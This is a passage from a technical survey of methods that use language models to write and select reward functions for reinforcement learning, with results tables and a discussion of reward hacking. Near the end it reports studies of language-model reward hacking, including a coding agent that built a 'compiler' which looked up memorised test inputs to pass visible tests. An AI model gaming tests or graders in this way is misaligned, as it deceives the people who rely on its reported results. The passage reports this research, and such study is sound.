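RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues, arranges the whole search history as a tree. Each node holds a reward program, the reasoning behind it, its task score and its component summary, and the node's children are revisions of that program. Unlike Eureka, RF-Agent can return to an old branch when a newer one stops improving.

To decide which reward to revise next, the program starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

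(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ(√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + v)

Q reflects the task scores of a node and its best descendants, and N counts visits to it. The square root is large for nodes with few visits. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early in a hard task, when most task scores are near zero and give the search little guidance. The weight λ shrinks over time.

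Suppose a parent has 10 visits. One child has a scaled Q of 0.9 and six visits, and another has a scaled Q of 0.5 and one visit. Ignoring v, their values at λ = 0.5 are about 1.35 and 1.60, so the search chooses the second reward, which has a lower Q but fewer visits. At λ = 0.1 the values are about 0.99 and 0.72, so it chooses the first.

At the chosen node, new rewards come from five kinds of prompt, which instruct the model to change the reward's structure, change only its weights, borrow components from high-scoring nodes, reason from the sequence of earlier revisions on that branch, or write something structurally different from rewards elsewhere in the tree. On three test tasks, replacing any one of these prompts with a plain revision prompt hurt performance.

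Gao and colleagues gave RF-Agent, Eureka and REvolve 80 candidates each per task on seven Isaac Gym tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, RF-Agent averaged a normalised score of 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. With GPT-4o, the averages were 2.68 and 2.00. Limiting each task's score to between 0 and 3, as Ma and colleagues did, cuts RF-Agent's lead with GPT-4o to 9% (1.58 against 1.45), but RF-Agent still scores about twice as high as Eureka with GPT-4o-mini (1.50 against 0.71). RF-Agent's tree search seems to help most when the model writes weak rewards.

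For ten two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues raised the limit to 512 candidates per method and used only GPT-4o-mini. On three tasks where expert rewards work well, including stacking blocks, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of the expert success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. RF-Agent uses its training runs better, but its main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it does not reduce the number of runs.

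### MLREF: reusing parts of rewards

A reward with a low score may still contain a good term. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward modules, each with a name, a list of inputs, code and a description of its purpose. In each round, the language model makes three revised versions of the pool by adding, deleting, correcting or replacing modules. For each version, a program builds one reward as a weighted sum of its modules and trains a policy on it.

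After training, MLREF discards any version whose task score falls too far below the best so far, then merges the modules from the remaining versions. If several versions contain a module with the same name, it keeps the one with the best result. If no version is good enough, MLREF restores the previous pool and includes the three failed attempts in the next prompt.

Each module's weight combines the language model's proposed weight with a measure of how closely the module's value followed the task score during the previous training run, allowing for a delay between them. Rarely used modules also receive a bonus so that training can test whether they help.

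A module's correlation with the task score is weak evidence that the module helped. A lifting bonus, for example, can rise because the agent is improving for some other reason. On a very sparse task, the task score may also stay at zero for the whole run, which leaves the correlation undefined. The search then has to rely mostly on the weights the language model proposed.

Liu and colleagues run three searches of nine rounds each, with three rewards per round, and keep the best result. This takes 81 training runs, compared with 80 each for Eureka and RF-Agent in the same study. During the search, all three methods use DeepSeek-V4-Flash and training runs of 3,000 epochs. They then train on the chosen reward for 20,000 epochs with five seeds.

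MLREF has the highest average normalised score on seven Isaac Gym tasks, 3.29 against 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 25.2% improvement over the best baseline. The lead depends entirely on Franka Cabinet, where MLREF succeeds almost every time and scores 13.7. If each task's score is limited to between 0 and 3, Eureka has the highest average at 1.83, followed by MLREF at 1.76 and RF-Agent at 1.70.

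On ten two-handed tasks, the average success rates are 70.8% for MLREF, 66.4% for Eureka and 65.1% for RF-Agent. Eureka did better than MLREF on seven of the ten. MLREF's average is higher because it did much better on the other three, which involve pouring from a kettle, lifting a pot and stacking blocks.

Liu and colleagues report that the pool made the search steadier, with fewer sharp drops between rounds. But a steadier search did not always produce a reliable reward. On a task in which a robot hand rotates an object, MLREF had a final score of 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69 across seeds, while Eureka had 17.11 with a standard deviation of 2.17.

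Without the pool, MLREF kept an average of 73.2% of its performance across three tasks. Nearly all of the loss came from block stacking, where success fell from 31.3% to 8.5%. The full system's success on that task had a standard deviation of 24.4 points, so this is limited evidence that the pool helps. Removing the step in which the language model analyses the task and earlier results reduced performance more, to 53.3% of the full system's.

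### Comparing the methods at similar cost

Later studies usually run Eureka's search once per task, with about 80 training runs, instead of taking the best of five searches as the original study did. The table shows average normalised scores on Isaac Gym from three studies. The averages in brackets were calculated with each task's score limited to between 0 and 3.

| Study | Language model | Candidates | Eureka | RF-Agent | New method in the study |
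|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 80 per method | 0.63 (0.71) | 1.70 (1.50) | RF-Agent |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 80 per method | 2.00 (1.45) | 2.68 (1.58) | RF-Agent |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 16 per round for R²E | 1.46 (1.44) | 2.15 (1.55) | R²E: 2.49 (1.64) |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 or 81 per method | 2.14 (1.83) | 2.63 (1.70) | MLREF: 3.29 (1.76) |

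The rows cover slightly different tasks and use different baselines, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In each study, the new method has the highest published average. The limit reduces most of the differences and reverses the order of Eureka and RF-Agent in the last row. Results on individual tasks also differ between studies, with RF-Agent beating Eureka on all six tasks in Chang and colleagues' study but on only two of seven in Liu and colleagues'.

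*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a more neutral test, in which researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh rebuilt published methods in one shared program, BIRD, and compared six of them with equal amounts of policy training. REvolve did best on three of four collections of robot tasks. On the fourth, it came behind RDA, which replaces the task score with a VLM's judgement. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

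The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, CARD and RDA where they applied. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked
- summarising the feedback
- scoring rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

A longer history helped, which supports Chang and colleagues' criticism of Eureka's short memory. Most of the other choices had small or uncertain effects.

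Simple changes to RDA were enough to beat the published methods. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and ended with five additions. One was to keep the current best reward until a new one beat it, and another, from RF-Agent, was to have the model plan the reward before writing code. ERA-S, a version that ranks rewards by the benchmark's own score, came first over 21 tasks, ahead of REvolve. It also came first without the development tasks.

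### Reliance on the task score

All the automated searches above except RDA rely on a task score that a program can compute for every trained policy. In R*, the critics help set the parameters, but the task score still ranks the rewards. Eureka needs the score for up to 400 policies per environment, as well as at checkpoints during training. A person could not realistically watch and grade that many policies for each new task.

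The score must also separate bad candidates from slightly better ones. If all 16 of Eureka's first rewards for a DoorKey-like task left the success rate at zero, its choice among them would be arbitrary. Like the agent, the search would get no useful signal before the first success. A score that counts completed subgoals would help, but someone would have to define those subgoals and write code to detect them.

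A score that leaves out part of the task objective can mislead the search. In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, the robot is supposed to hold a cup with both hands and swing it, but the success test checks only whether the cup is within 45 degrees of its target orientation. If a policy turned the cup without holding it properly, Eureka would count that as a success and could base the next round on the reward used to train that policy.

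The BIRD researchers found such gaps in HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and two raters from the research team judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned similar rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In Assistax, a benchmark for robots that assist patients, a policy scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

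## Dividing a training budget among candidates

Eureka gives every candidate the same amount of training, although many are useless. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one Eureka round on a MetaWorld task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight reward programs ran, but after a million simulator steps each, the best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) examined 684 candidates from a tree search on two-handed manipulation tasks. Of these, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt, yet each took a full training run. A designer could save most of that training by spotting weak candidates early, but early scores can be misleading.

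### When an early leader plateaus

Suppose a designer has two candidates, A and B, and enough simulator time for ten blocks of training. The table shows invented success rates for each candidate after each block it receives.

| Blocks received | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 78% |

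If the designer trains each candidate for one block and gives the other eight to the leader, the result is 42%. An equal split gives B five blocks, and it reaches 60%. If both train for four blocks and the leader gets the last two, B reaches 70%. After three blocks each, however, A is still ahead, so the outcome depends on a cut-off that the designer cannot know in advance.

Successive halving is a common compromise. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as repeatedly discarding the worse half of the candidates and doubling the resources for the rest. With eight candidates and full runs of eight blocks, the method compares scores after one, two and four blocks. It uses 20 blocks in total, compared with 64 for training all eight candidates fully.

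*Timestep Weighting* (2026) tests halving on a related problem, choosing training settings for image generation and robotics tasks. Halving used about half as much compute as trying every setting and matched or beat a standard reference on most tasks, but it missed the best setting on one robotics task. Halving cannot correct such a mistake, because a discarded candidate gets no more training. A candidate may also start slowly by chance, since runs of the same method in the same environment can differ greatly between seeds.

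### How ORSO works

ORSO, the method from Zhang and colleagues, pauses weak candidates instead of discarding them. It works as follows:

1. Generate reward programs with GPT-4 until K of them run under a random policy without crashing or returning infinite or undefined values.
2. Create a separate, untrained policy for each of the K candidates.
3. Use a selection rule to pick one candidate.
4. Resume training that candidate's policy on its own reward, for about 1% of the length of a full run.
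5. Measure the policy's task score and update the candidate's record.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out, then output the policy with the highest task score and the reward that produced it.

The selection rule compares candidates by task score, which has the same scale for all of them, and never uses the training reward. Each candidate reward has its own scale, and multiplying one by ten would make its returns ten times as large without improving the agent's behaviour.

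If the first K programs are all poor, no selection rule can find a good one. ORSO therefore generates a new set once any candidate has received a full run's worth of training, or when all candidates in a later set fall too far behind the best earlier policy. Half of the new programs are revisions of the best reward and half are fresh attempts, which makes the search less likely to get stuck revising a mediocre first design. ORSO trains every policy in the new set from scratch.

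### Three selection rules

Dividing a training budget among candidates resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Unlike a slot machine's average payout, which stays the same, a candidate's task score changes as its policy learns. Zhang and colleagues tested several rules from research on bandit problems.

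The simplest method is ε-greedy. With ε = 0.1, it picks the candidate with the highest average task score 90% of the time and a random candidate otherwise. The average includes all the low scores from early training, which penalises slow starters. In the example above, B needs eight blocks before its average (46%) passes A's (about 42%). While A leads, ε-greedy picks B only once in 20 selections, so it would take roughly 160 selections for B to receive eight blocks.

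Exp3 gives each candidate a weight and usually picks one with probability proportional to its weight. For a small share of picks, it chooses uniformly at random. After each pick, the candidate's weight grows according to its task score divided by the probability of picking it. A candidate with a 5% chance therefore gets 20 times its score as credit, which compensates for being picked rarely. Exp3 keeps exploring for longer than ε-greedy, but it also spends more training on poor candidates.

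D³RB, short for doubling data-driven regret balancing, comes from Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*. The regret of a selection is the gap between the best achievable task score and the score obtained. D³RB estimates each candidate's total regret after n selections as d√n and always picks the candidate with the lowest estimate. All candidates start with the same d, so at first they take turns. After each selection, the program checks whether

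average score + d/√n < highest average score of any candidate

with an allowance for measurement noise on both sides. If so, the candidate is doing worse than its d implies, and the program doubles d.

For example, suppose a candidate with d = 1 averages 0.2 after 16 selections, while another averages 0.6. Ignoring the allowance for noise, 0.2 + 1/4 is less than 0.6, so d doubles and the first candidate's estimated regret rises from 4 to 8. If the other candidate keeps d = 1, its estimate reaches 8 only after 64 selections. Each doubling cuts a candidate's share of the training to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The weaker candidate is still selected occasionally, so it can recover if its reward starts to work later.

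On a task like DoorKey-8×8, every candidate may score zero at first. D³RB and Exp3 then divide the training about evenly, while a typical ε-greedy program gives about 90% of it to whichever candidate wins the tie-break.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Pacchiano and colleagues prove a limit on D³RB's total regret. Suppose the best of M candidates never has a total regret above d√n after n selections. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, D³RB's regret after T selections is then at most

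dM√T + d²√(MT)

with high probability. Training only the best candidate would give a limit of d√T, so not knowing which one it is multiplies the limit by M + d√M. For d = 1, this factor is 6 with four candidates and 20 with 16. These are worst-case figures, but they show why adding candidates has a cost. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025), which uses D³RB to choose among whole agents during training, notes that the limit matches the known lower bound for this kind of problem.

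Zhang and colleagues prove a tighter regret bound for ORSO under a strong assumption. They assume that one candidate has a cumulative task score at least as high as every other candidate's after any equal number of selections, and that its average score keeps rising. Each candidate's total regret is then at most about six times the best candidate's own regret, plus a term for noisy scores, so ORSO can waste only a limited amount of training on a poor reward.

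The invented example violates this assumption because A's cumulative score stays ahead of B's until the seventh block, so neither candidate leads throughout. The tighter guarantee covers a best candidate that starts slowly only if no other candidate starts faster. Pacchiano and colleagues' limit still applies when the curves cross, but it becomes weaker the further the eventual winner falls behind early.

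### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks. Two are simple balancing tasks, two involve running robots, and two involve a robot hand rotating an object. The hand tasks have sparse task rewards, which count the steps on which the object is close to its target orientation. The experiments divided budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs among 4, 8 or 16 candidates, with three seeds for each combination. The baseline, naive selection, trains each candidate fully before moving to the next, as Eureka does.

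ORSO matched or exceeded human-designed rewards on average across the tasks once the budget reached 10 runs. At 15 runs, its average task score was 56% higher than that of naive selection. On one graphics card, ORSO matched the human-designed rewards about as quickly as naive selection did on up to eight. Zhang and colleagues estimated these times from the duration of one PPO iteration.

Some of the 56% may have come from ORSO's initial check. Charts of individual runs on the Allegro hand, one of the two robot hands, show that naive selection started with many invalid programs, which ORSO would have replaced before training. The comparison between selection rules avoids this problem because every rule ran inside ORSO. D³RB did best on average, closely followed by Exp3. Even ε-greedy and a rule that tries each candidate five times before committing to one did much better than naive selection,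 so most of the benefit seems to come from not training every candidate to the end.

For the Allegro hand, ORSO selected a reward that gives exp(−2d), where d is the distance from the target orientation, plus 20 when d is below 0.05, minus a small penalty for large actions. The code calculates d by subtracting two quaternions, which are four-number descriptions of an orientation. Every orientation has two of these, with opposite signs, so d can be large when the object is already in the right orientation. A reviewer could reasonably have rejected this code, but ORSO kept it because it selects rewards by task score.

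Another test used up to 96 candidates for Ant, a four-legged running robot, with a budget of 15 full training runs. An equal split would have given each of the 96 only about 16% of a run. D³RB consistently found an effective reward, whereas the greedier rules depended more on luck and Exp3 spent too long exploring. To check D³RB's choices, Zhang and colleagues fully trained five policies on each of the 96 rewards. The average scores ranged from 0 to 10.24, and the rewards D³RB had picked scored between 9.55 and 10.24.

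These scores also help explain how many candidates a designer needs. Sixteen of the 96 rewards scored above 9. The chance that a random set includes at least one of them is about 52% for a set of four, 77% for eight, and 95% for 16. Going from eight to 16 candidates adds 18 percentage points to that chance but halves the training available per candidate. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 16 candidates and found that eight worked best, with as large a budget as possible.

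ORSO outputs a policy as well as a reward, and a good policy can come from a lucky run. Pacchiano and colleagues ran D³RB on identical copies of one unreliable algorithm in a simple bandit problem. D³RB's total regret was 431, against 5,892 for Exp3, because it shifted its selections to the copies that happened to do well. Favoring lucky runs is useful if the designer only needs a working policy, but a reward's score in the search is weak evidence that it will work again if reused.

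### Three or four candidates

Wang and colleagues tested selection on a training budget small enough for an ordinary processor. In their best-of-3 method, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes three rewards independently, and an agent trains on each for a 500-episode probe run. A new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes on the reward with the best probe result. The table compares this method with two others that also use 4,500 episodes in total. One of them is their diagnostic refinement, in which the model revises a single reward after each probe run. The first row, with 3,000 episodes, is for reference.

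| Use of the budget | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 3,000 episodes | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| One reward, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% | – |
| Best of three | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Diagnostic refinement | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

Choosing among three rewards helped greatly on DoorKey-8×8, while longer training on one reward did not help. Most rewards there either worked almost every time or hardly ever. If each reward has a 58.3% chance of working and the probe runs always identify a working one when there is one, the chance of finding one among three is 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%, which is almost exactly the observed result.

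On KeyCorridor, by contrast, training longer on one reward raised success to 54.8%, close to the 60.1% from best-of-3. Much of the apparent benefit of selection there could therefore have been obtained by using the extra episodes to train on a single reward. Diagnostic refinement had a higher average than best-of-3, but with 10 seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 54.8 points. On UnlockPickup, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box, the two methods tied at 24.3%, and neither solved the task.

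Wang and colleagues also tested a small population search with the same number of model calls and episodes as the longest diagnostic refinement. Haiku writes two rewards, and each gets a 375-episode probe run. The program keeps the one with the better task results, and Haiku writes two revisions of it using only the numerical results. After probe runs for both revisions, the best of the four rewards gets 3,000 episodes of training. With the complete interface description in the prompt, this search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic refinement. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.15 and 0.34).

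Unlike diagnostic refinement, the population search can reject a bad revision. Diagnostic refinement trains on the latest version of the reward, and if it uses all three revisions, the last one goes into full training without a probe run.

### How long a probe run should be

If a probe run ends before the agent's first success, a good reward scores the same as a useless one. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the probe runs in diagnostic refinement, with three seeds per length, and measured success after full training.

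| Probe length | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 episodes | 67% | 49% |
| 500 episodes | 100% | 40% |
| 800 episodes | 98% | 100% |

On DoorKey-8×8, two of the three runs with 300-episode probes succeeded and the third failed completely. On KeyCorridor, all three runs with 800-episode probes reached 100%. Using three 800-episode probes instead of three 300-episode probes raises the total from 3,900 to 5,400 episodes, a 38% increase.

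The improvement on KeyCorridor is uncertain. Success fell from 300-episode to 500-episode probes, and each length used newly generated rewards. Average success on this task ranged from 35% to 87% across Wang and colleagues' other tests of diagnostic refinement that used Haiku, 500-episode probes and the default diagnostic settings, so three good runs in a row could partly be luck. The results support trying longer probes on a hard task, but they don't establish 800 episodes as the right length.

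Reusing the results of probe runs in later training reduces the total training needed. Wang and colleagues discard the probe policies, so up to a third of the 4,500 episodes serve only to choose or revise the reward. ORSO continues training the same policies. Li and colleagues mention another option, in which candidates share a store of past experience and the program recalculates the rewards for each candidate. This does not work directly with PPO, which learns from fresh experience gathered by the current policy.

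### Sampling, probing or revising

The best use of extra training depends on how much of the variation in results comes from differences between rewards. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five training seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, differences between rewards accounted for 96% of the variance in success, with a confidence interval from 66% to 100%. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they accounted for about 7%, although that estimate is very uncertain. A designer can estimate this share roughly by training twice on each of two or three rewards.

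If results vary much more between rewards than between repeated training runs with the same reward, sampling more candidates is a good choice. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several attempts. Sampling more candidates helps less as the model improves. With the complete interface description, the first reward from DeepSeek V4 Pro led to 99.5% success on DoorKey-8×8, so a second candidate could raise success by at most 0.5 percentage points.

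If repeated runs of the same reward differ widely, or every probe score is near zero, new candidates are hard to compare, and longer or repeated probes are more useful than additional candidates. On Hopper, training longer with the default reward helped more than any change to the reward. The average return rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600, while the best result from a generated reward was 525.

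Revision makes most sense when the best candidate partly works, or when independent candidates share the same mistake. If the model misreads the interface in nearly every program, one correction to the prompt or the code may help more than several fresh attempts. But revision can go on too long. Li and colleagues' method, ARBO, uses a fixed schedule in which a language-model agent starts with fresh designs, revises the best one, and returns to fresh designs after several rounds without improvement. Removing the fresh designs eliminated most of ARBO's advantage on a power-grid task with sparse feedback, but made no difference on traffic-signal control, where feedback comes at every step.

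ARBO also shows that better proposals can reduce total training even when each candidate trains for just as long. The agent that writes the reward code can first search the full record of earlier rewards, training curves and error messages. With 128 fully trained candidates per method, ARBO averaged 91.8% success on ten two-handed tasks, against 79.2% for Eureka, the best of the five other methods. After 64 candidates, ARBO had already passed Eureka's final result.

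## How a generated reward diverges from the task

The search methods in the last two sections compare candidates by task score because an agent can earn a high training reward and still fail the task. Wang and colleagues describe a generated program for DoorKey-8×8 that gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it a large reward, but it completed the task in only about 5% of attempts.

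### How much walking forward can pay

MiniGrid limits a DoorKey episode on an n×n grid to 10n² steps, which is 640 on the 8×8 version. If the reward program checks only which action the agent chose, walking into a wall also counts as a forward step, so the bonus of 0.02 per forward step can add up to 640 × 0.02 = 12.8. The reward for reaching the goal is always below 1, so the bonus from 50 forward steps is enough to exceed it.

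The agent trains on discounted rewards, which narrows the gap. The table compares three behaviours, including the forward bonus in each case.

| Behaviour | Total reward | Discounted at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward on all 640 steps | 12.8 | about 2.0 |
| Tight circle, with a turn after every forward step | 6.4 | about 1.0 |
| Reaching the goal on step 30, with 15 forward steps | 1.26 | about 0.98 |

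Even after discounting, moving in a tight circle yields slightly more reward than solving the task quickly, and a wider circle yields more still because it needs fewer turns. The reward also discourages an agent that already knows the way from finishing. If the agent is next to the goal on step 30, taking the last step gives about 0.98 and ends the episode, while walking forward until the time limit is worth about 2. Finishing would be the better choice only if the bonus were below roughly 0.01 per step.

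The bonus is also much easier to find than the goal. An untrained agent that picks among DoorKey's seven actions at random takes about 91 forward steps per episode and collects a total bonus of 1.8, but it almost never reaches the goal. Training therefore reinforces moving forward from the first episode.

Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, one of the two failures they saw repeatedly when they read the generated programs. The problem long predates language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small area and kept collecting the same items instead of finishing the race. They argue that every added shaping term is something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they have fewer such terms. A potential-based bonus would have prevented the circling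 on DoorKey.

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem in terms of how two reward functions rank policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, which here is the training reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

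J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the DoorKey example, π walks in circles and π′ goes to the goal. π′ has the higher return under the sparse (true) reward, but π has the higher return under the training (proxy) reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return. Two policies may still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

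A cleaning robot shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose the robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it and the true reward never rank two sets of cleaned rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable.

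That second result depends on the robot following a fixed plan. If robots can also act at random, one might clean only the attic, one day in ten, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first averages 0.1 under both the proxy and the true reward, while the second averages 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two rewards now rank the robots in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

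### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected return under one can never lower it under the other. They prove that, on the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

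The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If a policy has some chance of taking every action in every state, small changes to it can shift its visit counts in any feasible direction, and each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If this direction differs between the two rewards, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If it is the same, the rewards rank all policies identically.

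Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. With a finite list of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

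A potential-based bonus preserves the task's ranking of policies exactly, but a generated shaping reward without that guarantee can rank some policies wrongly. This happens even with sensible one-time DoorKey bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. An agent that always opens the door but never reaches the goal earns 0.45, while an agent that completes the task quickly in one attempt out of five, and otherwise does nothing, averages about 0.28. The sparse reward ranks the second agent higher because the first never reaches the goal.

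Those bonuses are still useful, because the best policy under them also completes the task and the agent can keep improving until it finishes the task. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. It treats a harmful policy that training would never reach the same as one that training is likely to find. The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so the flags in a DoorKey program would have to be part of the state. They advise using an imperfect reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

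*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply to trained agents. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

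The choice of base policy matters a great deal. Agents trained on DoorKey-8×8 without shaping succeed 2.3% of the time, so an agent that circles and succeeds 5% of the time has not fallen below them. It has still failed to learn the task. Elsewhere in MiniGrid, generated rewards did leave agents worse off than no shaping. Wang and colleagues report the following average success rates:

| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | Human-designed reward |
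|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap (cross a gap in a strip of lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| FourRooms (find a goal across four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |

On the other six MiniGrid tasks, the first generated reward did better than no shaping, although the rate stayed below 1% on two of them. Agents can partly or fully learn all three tasks in the table from the sparse reward, so a shaping reward has more room to lower performance on them. The FourRooms result shows that shaping rewards written by people can also be harmful.

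### What changes as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine rewards with three kinds of flaw for four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different sizes on each reward and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned less true reward.

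| Kind of flaw | Meaning | Example from traffic control | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right quantities with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different quantity used for the same idea | Average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The right quantity measured in too small an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

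Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds reliably, but wrong weights often did little harm. The forward-step bonus is closer to the ontological kind because it uses movement as a measure of progress.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down. Because most of the cars were on the highway, this raised the average speed even though the stopped car was stuck on the ramp with its passengers.

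Longer training could have the same effect as a larger network. In Riverraid, the true reward at first rose with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, then fell as training continued. A reward that looks good in a 500-episode probe run may therefore diverge from the task in the 3,000-episode run that follows.

Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy reward was highly correlated with the true reward. In most cases, the two were positively correlated over the agents' own behaviour, and the correlation was weaker at the end of training than near the beginning. Screening a candidate reward on episodes from agents early in training can therefore make it look safer than it is.

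Later work has complicated the idea that more capable agents hack more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis that supports it. A reward compresses a complex objective into one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score, and stronger optimisation is more likely to find the shortcuts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold of scale in a coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in language models that, when probed directly, also showed measurable signs of modelling what the grader would accept.

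*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend across 30 programming tasks. Coding agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. The gap grew with program length, and at the 90th percentile it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, including failures caused by ordinary bugs, so stronger models may have smaller gaps partly because they program better.

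A possible reason for the mixed results is that a more capable agent is better both at the task and at exploiting the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested how the availability of legitimate reward affects hacking in small language models. During training, the models solved problems properly for a period before some returned to hacking. The study then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Hacking took over again sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never returned to hacking.

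Sparse-reward tasks start out with this kind of scarcity, so a badly designed bonus has almost no competition early in training.

### Misread actions and weak terms

In the other failure that Wang and colleagues saw repeatedly, programs written from the basic prompt misused the environment's interface. A program that treats a left turn as a step to the left may reward the agent for turning on the spot. If a bonus depends on a field that does not exist, the agent may never receive it.

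A generated reward can be useful even when it contains an error. The robot-hand reward that ORSO selected subtracted orientations incorrectly but still trained a good policy, because the error affected only some of the situations the agent encountered.

Even a correct reward term can be too small to outweigh the entropy bonus, which keeps the agent's actions random. Wang and colleagues found few generated rewards with this fault, and found it hard to distinguish from training that had failed for another reason. Many PPO implementations rescale their estimates of each action's benefit in every batch, so a reward term's absolute size matters less than its size relative to the other rewards.

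Penalties can also be too weak. Pan and colleagues tested four misweighted rewards. Making the penalty for lane changes too small caused true reward to fall suddenly, but doing the same to the penalty for acceleration or for the health costs of a pandemic policy did not. Whether a penalty is large enough depends on what the agent can gain by ignoring it.

### An early subtask that pays too well

A reward for an early subtask can discourage the agent from moving on to the next one. The first DoorKey-8×8 reward program that Wang and colleagues publish gives one-time bonuses, plus 0.01 on every timestep while the agent holds the key. The per-timestep reward appears to stop once the door is open.

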